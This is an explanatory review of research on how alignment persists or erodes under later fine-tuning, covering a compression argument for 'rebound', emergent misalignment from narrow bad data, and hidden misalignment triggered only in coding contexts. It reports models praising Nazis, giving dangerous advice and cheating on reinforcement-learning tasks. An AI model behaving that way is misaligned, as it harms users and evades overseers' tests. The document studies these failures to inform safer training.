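Ji and colleagues treat training as the search for a single code that compresses three datasets at once: a large one for pre-training, a small one for alignment, and a very small one for later training. They argue that adding the third dataset harms the code's performance on the alignment data far more than on the pre-training data. Training can be treated as compression because the training loss measures, in different units, the size of the compressed data. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten bits.

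If a model's answers follow the frequencies in its training data, later training weakens a habit more when fewer examples support it. Suppose the alignment data contains 1,000 examples of one habit, the pre-training data contains a million examples of another, and later training adds 100 examples that contradict each. The model then follows the alignment habit 91% of the time, down from 100%, and the pre-training habit 99.99% of the time. The first drop is about 900 times as large as the second.

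Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, and the stiffer spring stretches less. In their version, the force $F$ satisfies

$$F \propto |\mathcal{D}_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\mathcal{D}_i}),$$

where the size of dataset $i$ acts as the stiffness, and the change in the KL divergence between the model and that dataset acts as the stretch. In the pipeline of Tice and colleagues, base-model training used roughly 1,800 times as many tokens as the safety demonstrations. If the analogy held exactly, later training would move the model about 1,800 times as far from the safety demonstrations as from the pre-training text.

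To make the argument precise, let $k$ be the size of the pre-training set and $l$ the size of the later set, both as multiples of the size of the alignment set. Let $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ be the frequency of a response in the pre-training, alignment and later data, each scaled so that its average is 1. A code fitted to all three datasets relies on the pooled frequency

$$X = \frac{kX_1 + X_2 + lX_3}{k + 1 + l}.$$

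The average of $X_i \log X$ measures how well the code suits dataset $i$, and a higher value means a shorter file. Ji and colleagues calculate that, as $l$ grows, this score changes about $k$ times as fast for the alignment data as for the pre-training data.

#### What the theorem assumes

The factor of $k$ follows from their assumptions, but the direction of the change does not support their conclusion. Write $c = \mathbb{E}[1/X_1] - 1$, which is positive whenever some responses are more common than others. When $k$ is large and $l$ is close to zero,

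$$\frac{d}{dl}\,\mathbb{E}[X_2 \log X] \approx \frac{c}{k}, \qquad \frac{d}{dl}\,\mathbb{E}[X_1 \log X] \approx -\frac{c}{k^2}.$$

The pooled code fits the pre-training text almost perfectly and everything else poorly. Adding unrelated data weakens the fit to the pre-training text and makes the code slightly better for the alignment data. Ji and colleagues also find a positive derivative for the alignment data. They interpret it as a deterioration, but under their definition a higher score means better compression. They find a positive derivative for the pre-training data too, because their approximation drops a term as large as the result.

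The counting argument still works, but only when the later data contradicts the alignment data. Mathematics and programming data mostly does not contradict the alignment data, so if harmless training weakens refusals, the pooled code does not explain why.

The theorem also describes a model fitted to all the data at once, whereas developers train on one dataset after another. A pooled code would be the same whatever the order of the datasets, so it cannot represent the extra influence of the most recent data. Ji and colleagues further assume that response frequencies in the three datasets are independent and follow the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution. They name the choice of distribution as their main theoretical limitation. Independence is also doubtful, since alignment data uses the same language as pre-training text and often covers the same subjects.

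### Do models spring back?

The experiments of Ji and colleagues do not depend on whether the proof holds. In one set, they fine-tuned three Llama base models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on instruction, truthfulness or safety data and saved a copy after each third of the training. They then trained later copies to imitate the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies to imitate later ones. The training loss was lower in all 27 comparisons when the later copy imitated the earlier one. With the instruction data and the 7-billion-parameter model, for example, the loss was 0.167 when the last copy imitated the first and 0.235 in the other direction.

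They take this as evidence that models resist alignment and easily revert after it. But training in the two directions used different target texts, and the earlier copies' answers may have been easier to predict. Some of the gaps were also tiny, and the smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721.

Another set of experiments tested an effect the researchers call rebound. They trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones, and measured how often the models wrote positive text. Models with more positive training started out more positive, but after a little negative training their share of positive text fell faster and they ended up more negative than models with less positive training. The decline then slowed. The researchers found the same pattern when they used safe and unsafe conversations instead of reviews.

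Recency alone doesn't easily explain why the better-trained models ended up worse, since all of them saw the same negative data last. The speed of the fall is easier to explain, because a model trained on 10,000 positive reviews assigns lower probability to negative ones, which gives it a higher loss and usually larger updates.

The pattern also appeared when the team reversed the order, training on negative reviews first and positive ones afterwards. Rebound therefore does not depend on whether the model learned the good or the bad behaviour first. If rebound is a general property of fine-tuning, it should also help developers remove bad behaviour that a model has recently picked up.

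#### Larger models and longer pre-training

Ji and colleagues found more rebound in larger models. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' performance fell faster at first and more slowly later. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also showed rebound. They also tested checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small public model, from different points in its pre-training. Performance fell more steeply after 3 trillion tokens of pre-training than after 2 trillion, and the trend was the same between 0.1 and 1 trillion.

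This matches what Springer and colleagues found for general ability. The cause is uncertain here too, because the later TinyLlama checkpoints may also have had a lower learning rate.

The greater limitation for everyday fine-tuning is that the second dataset always taught the opposite of the first. A model that writes negative reviews after training on negative reviews may just be learning its new task. Separating this from a pull towards pre-training would require a neutral second dataset. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not follow a model through all of pre-training and alignment.

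### A long run of harmless training

Tice and colleagues took their finished models, which differed in the documents about AI in their pre-training data, and trained them further on neutral data. This data was 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python problems, in about 1.9 million conversations. It had 18% as many tokens as the original supervised fine-tuning, and they used the same training settings. At intervals they measured how often each model chose the harmful action in their scenarios about high-stakes decisions.

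The models generally kept their post-training rates instead of returning to the rates they had shown as base models. Tice and colleagues report no sign of the rebound they had expected from Ji and colleagues' theory. The model trained on documents about misbehaving AI is the most informative case because post-training had improved its behaviour the most, so it had the most room to fall back.

The effects of the good documents lasted too, and Tice and colleagues conclude that such documents robustly change a model's tendencies. But the model trained without added documents also kept what it had gained from ordinary post-training, so the experiment gives no evidence that alignment from pre-training lasts longer than alignment from post-training.

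It was also an easy test. The models had already seen the multiple-choice questions in midtraining and again, as conversations, in supervised fine-tuning, and the Python problems came from the same family of public datasets as the fine-tuning data. Training on familiar material produces small updates, so it should change little of what a model has already learned. The school mathematics that weakened refusals in Maini and colleagues' models was probably less familiar. They also measured compliance with harmful requests, and refusal may be more fragile than a choice between two described actions.

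Nor did the test include reinforcement learning, which can weaken the effect of alignment documents even when its tasks are harmless.

### Narrow bad training

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example starts behaving badly in many other areas. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after fine-tuning models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, although their training data contained nothing like that.

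Tice and colleagues tested whether early alignment data protects against this. They fine-tuned four of their models, including the one trained on good documents, on three sets of bad advice about health, money and extreme sports. The fine-tuned models then answered open questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and another language model scored the answers for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was coherent, so that nonsense did not inflate the misalignment rate.

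All four models became broadly misaligned on all three datasets, and no pre-training mixture consistently did better than the others. The model trained on good documents had behaved best before, but after training on risky financial advice it recommended absolute censorship to prevent conflict.

These results fit the counting argument better than the harmless run does, because bad advice directly contradicts what the model learned about good conduct. The good documents fit it less well, because the model saw far more of them than of safety demonstrations, but they offered no clear protection. This may be because the documents described how AI systems behave in dramatic situations, while the bad examples showed the assistant answering ordinary questions.

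### Repairing the damage afterwards

A developer who finds that a model behaves badly can retrain it on examples of good behavior. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested how completely this fixes the problem. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of good conversation. The user messages came from Anthropic-HH, and GPT-4.1 wrote the answers.

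They repeated each run three times and asked each model eight open questions, 100 times each. They then asked the questions again with an instruction to format the answer as Python code. This instruction makes the conversation resemble the insecure-code data without asking for bad behaviour.

After training on 10,000 good conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions and did about as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. With the coding instruction, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without it, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

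After good-conduct training, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned. That is about ten of the 2,400 answers from three runs of 800, and most of them came from two of the eight questions. Earlier work on insecure code had found misaligned answers in up to 65% of cases in coding contexts, so the training had removed most of the problem. A rate of 0.41% could still matter in a product that handles millions of coding requests, and a developer who ran only standard tests would miss the misalignment.

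The same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1, and in GPT-4o when the user messages came from a different public dataset. It also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, after as many as 43,000 good conversations. The finding therefore does not depend on one model or one source of good data.

Dubiński and colleagues also cite a more realistic case from 2025, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave safety training to models that had learned to cheat on reinforcement learning tasks. Misaligned behaviour disappeared in tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of agents. The safety training had used chat-like prompts, so it may have corrected the models' behaviour only in the kinds of situations it covered.

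### Mixing good data in from the start

Mixing the good conversations with the insecure code hid the misalignment just as effectively as adding them afterwards, but left far more of it in the model. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave misaligned answers.

| Training | Plain questions | Coding context |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, mixed with good conversations | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, mixed with good conversations | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
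| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | near zero | 0.41% |

GPT-4.1 did worse in the coding context, giving misaligned answers at rates of 31.2% and 43.3% for the two mixtures. It still gave some misaligned answers in that context when insecure code made up only 5% of the training data.

Order is a plausible explanation for the difference between mixing and repairing. A model that sees good conversations and insecure code together can fit both by behaving badly in coding contexts and well everywhere else, and the insecure code keeps reinforcing the bad behavior until training ends. When the good conversations come last, nothing reinforces the bad behavior any more, and the model starts to forget it, which helps the developer. But the runs also differed in how much good and bad data they used, so the table can't show how much of the gap is due to order.

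Including good examples in the same format as the bad ones did not prevent the problem either. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained something poisonous. The rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. When questions mentioned fishing or the sea, it gave misaligned answers up to 8.7% of the time in the examples the team highlights, and these answers were bad in ways unrelated to food.

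Another approach, called inoculation prompting, keeps the bad examples but adds an instruction that makes the behaviour appropriate, such as a request for wrong answers. This is meant to teach the model to behave that way only when asked. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained this way also often misbehaved broadly when the instruction was present. Training on on-policy data, meaning answers the model had written itself, reduced the problem. When GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers and then asked unrelated questions with the instruction present, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if the training answers were its own and 21.6% if they were another model's.

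All these experiments used small supervised fine-tuning runs, and Dubiński and colleagues describe them as a toy setting. In a real pipeline, bad examples would more likely enter by accident, as faulty tasks or badly checked data. The developer might then not know which contexts to test.

### Repeating alignment data or putting it last

A developer who plans several more training stages can repeat some alignment data in each one or save it for the end. The better choice depends largely on what those stages contain.

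If the later data is harmless, replaying a small share of the alignment data may be enough to preserve alignment. Li, Tang and colleagues kept their safety comments working through mathematics training with the help of about 30 repeated examples, though they also prompted the model to begin with a comment. The 1% of old text that Bethune and colleagues recommend is a weaker guide because they did not measure refusals.

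If the later data may contain bad examples, the results for GPT-4o favour putting good-conduct training last. The amount of this training also matters, as misaligned answers fell when Dubiński and colleagues raised the number of good conversations from 100 to 10,000. Even the largest of these sets is small beside the 150,000 safety conversations that Tice and colleagues used in supervised fine-tuning. Far fewer examples can restore a simple habit, as when Zheng and colleagues used ten examples of refusal to bring back refusals in Llama 2.

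Putting alignment training last can erode the skills the model has just learned, as alignment training does to pre-trained knowledge. Alignment training also seems to work best in situations like those in its data, so a final stage made only of chat would be a poor way to restore alignment in a model that has just learned to write code or act as an agent. A developer could add examples of good conduct in coding and agent tasks to the final stage, though Dubiński and colleagues did not test this.

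None of these experiments compares models trained on the same alignment data that differ only in whether the data is spread out or saved for last. A direct test could train three models on the same 10,000 good conversations, spreading them through a later stage for the first model, putting them all at the end for the second, and splitting them between those two placements for the third. It would need to measure the models' conduct in ordinary conversations and in contexts that resemble the later data, along with the skills the later stage was meant to teach.

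Publishers of open models can do neither once other people fine-tune their models. They depend on whatever alignment the model had at release. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, alignment lasted through familiar, harmless training but not through training on a narrow set of bad examples.
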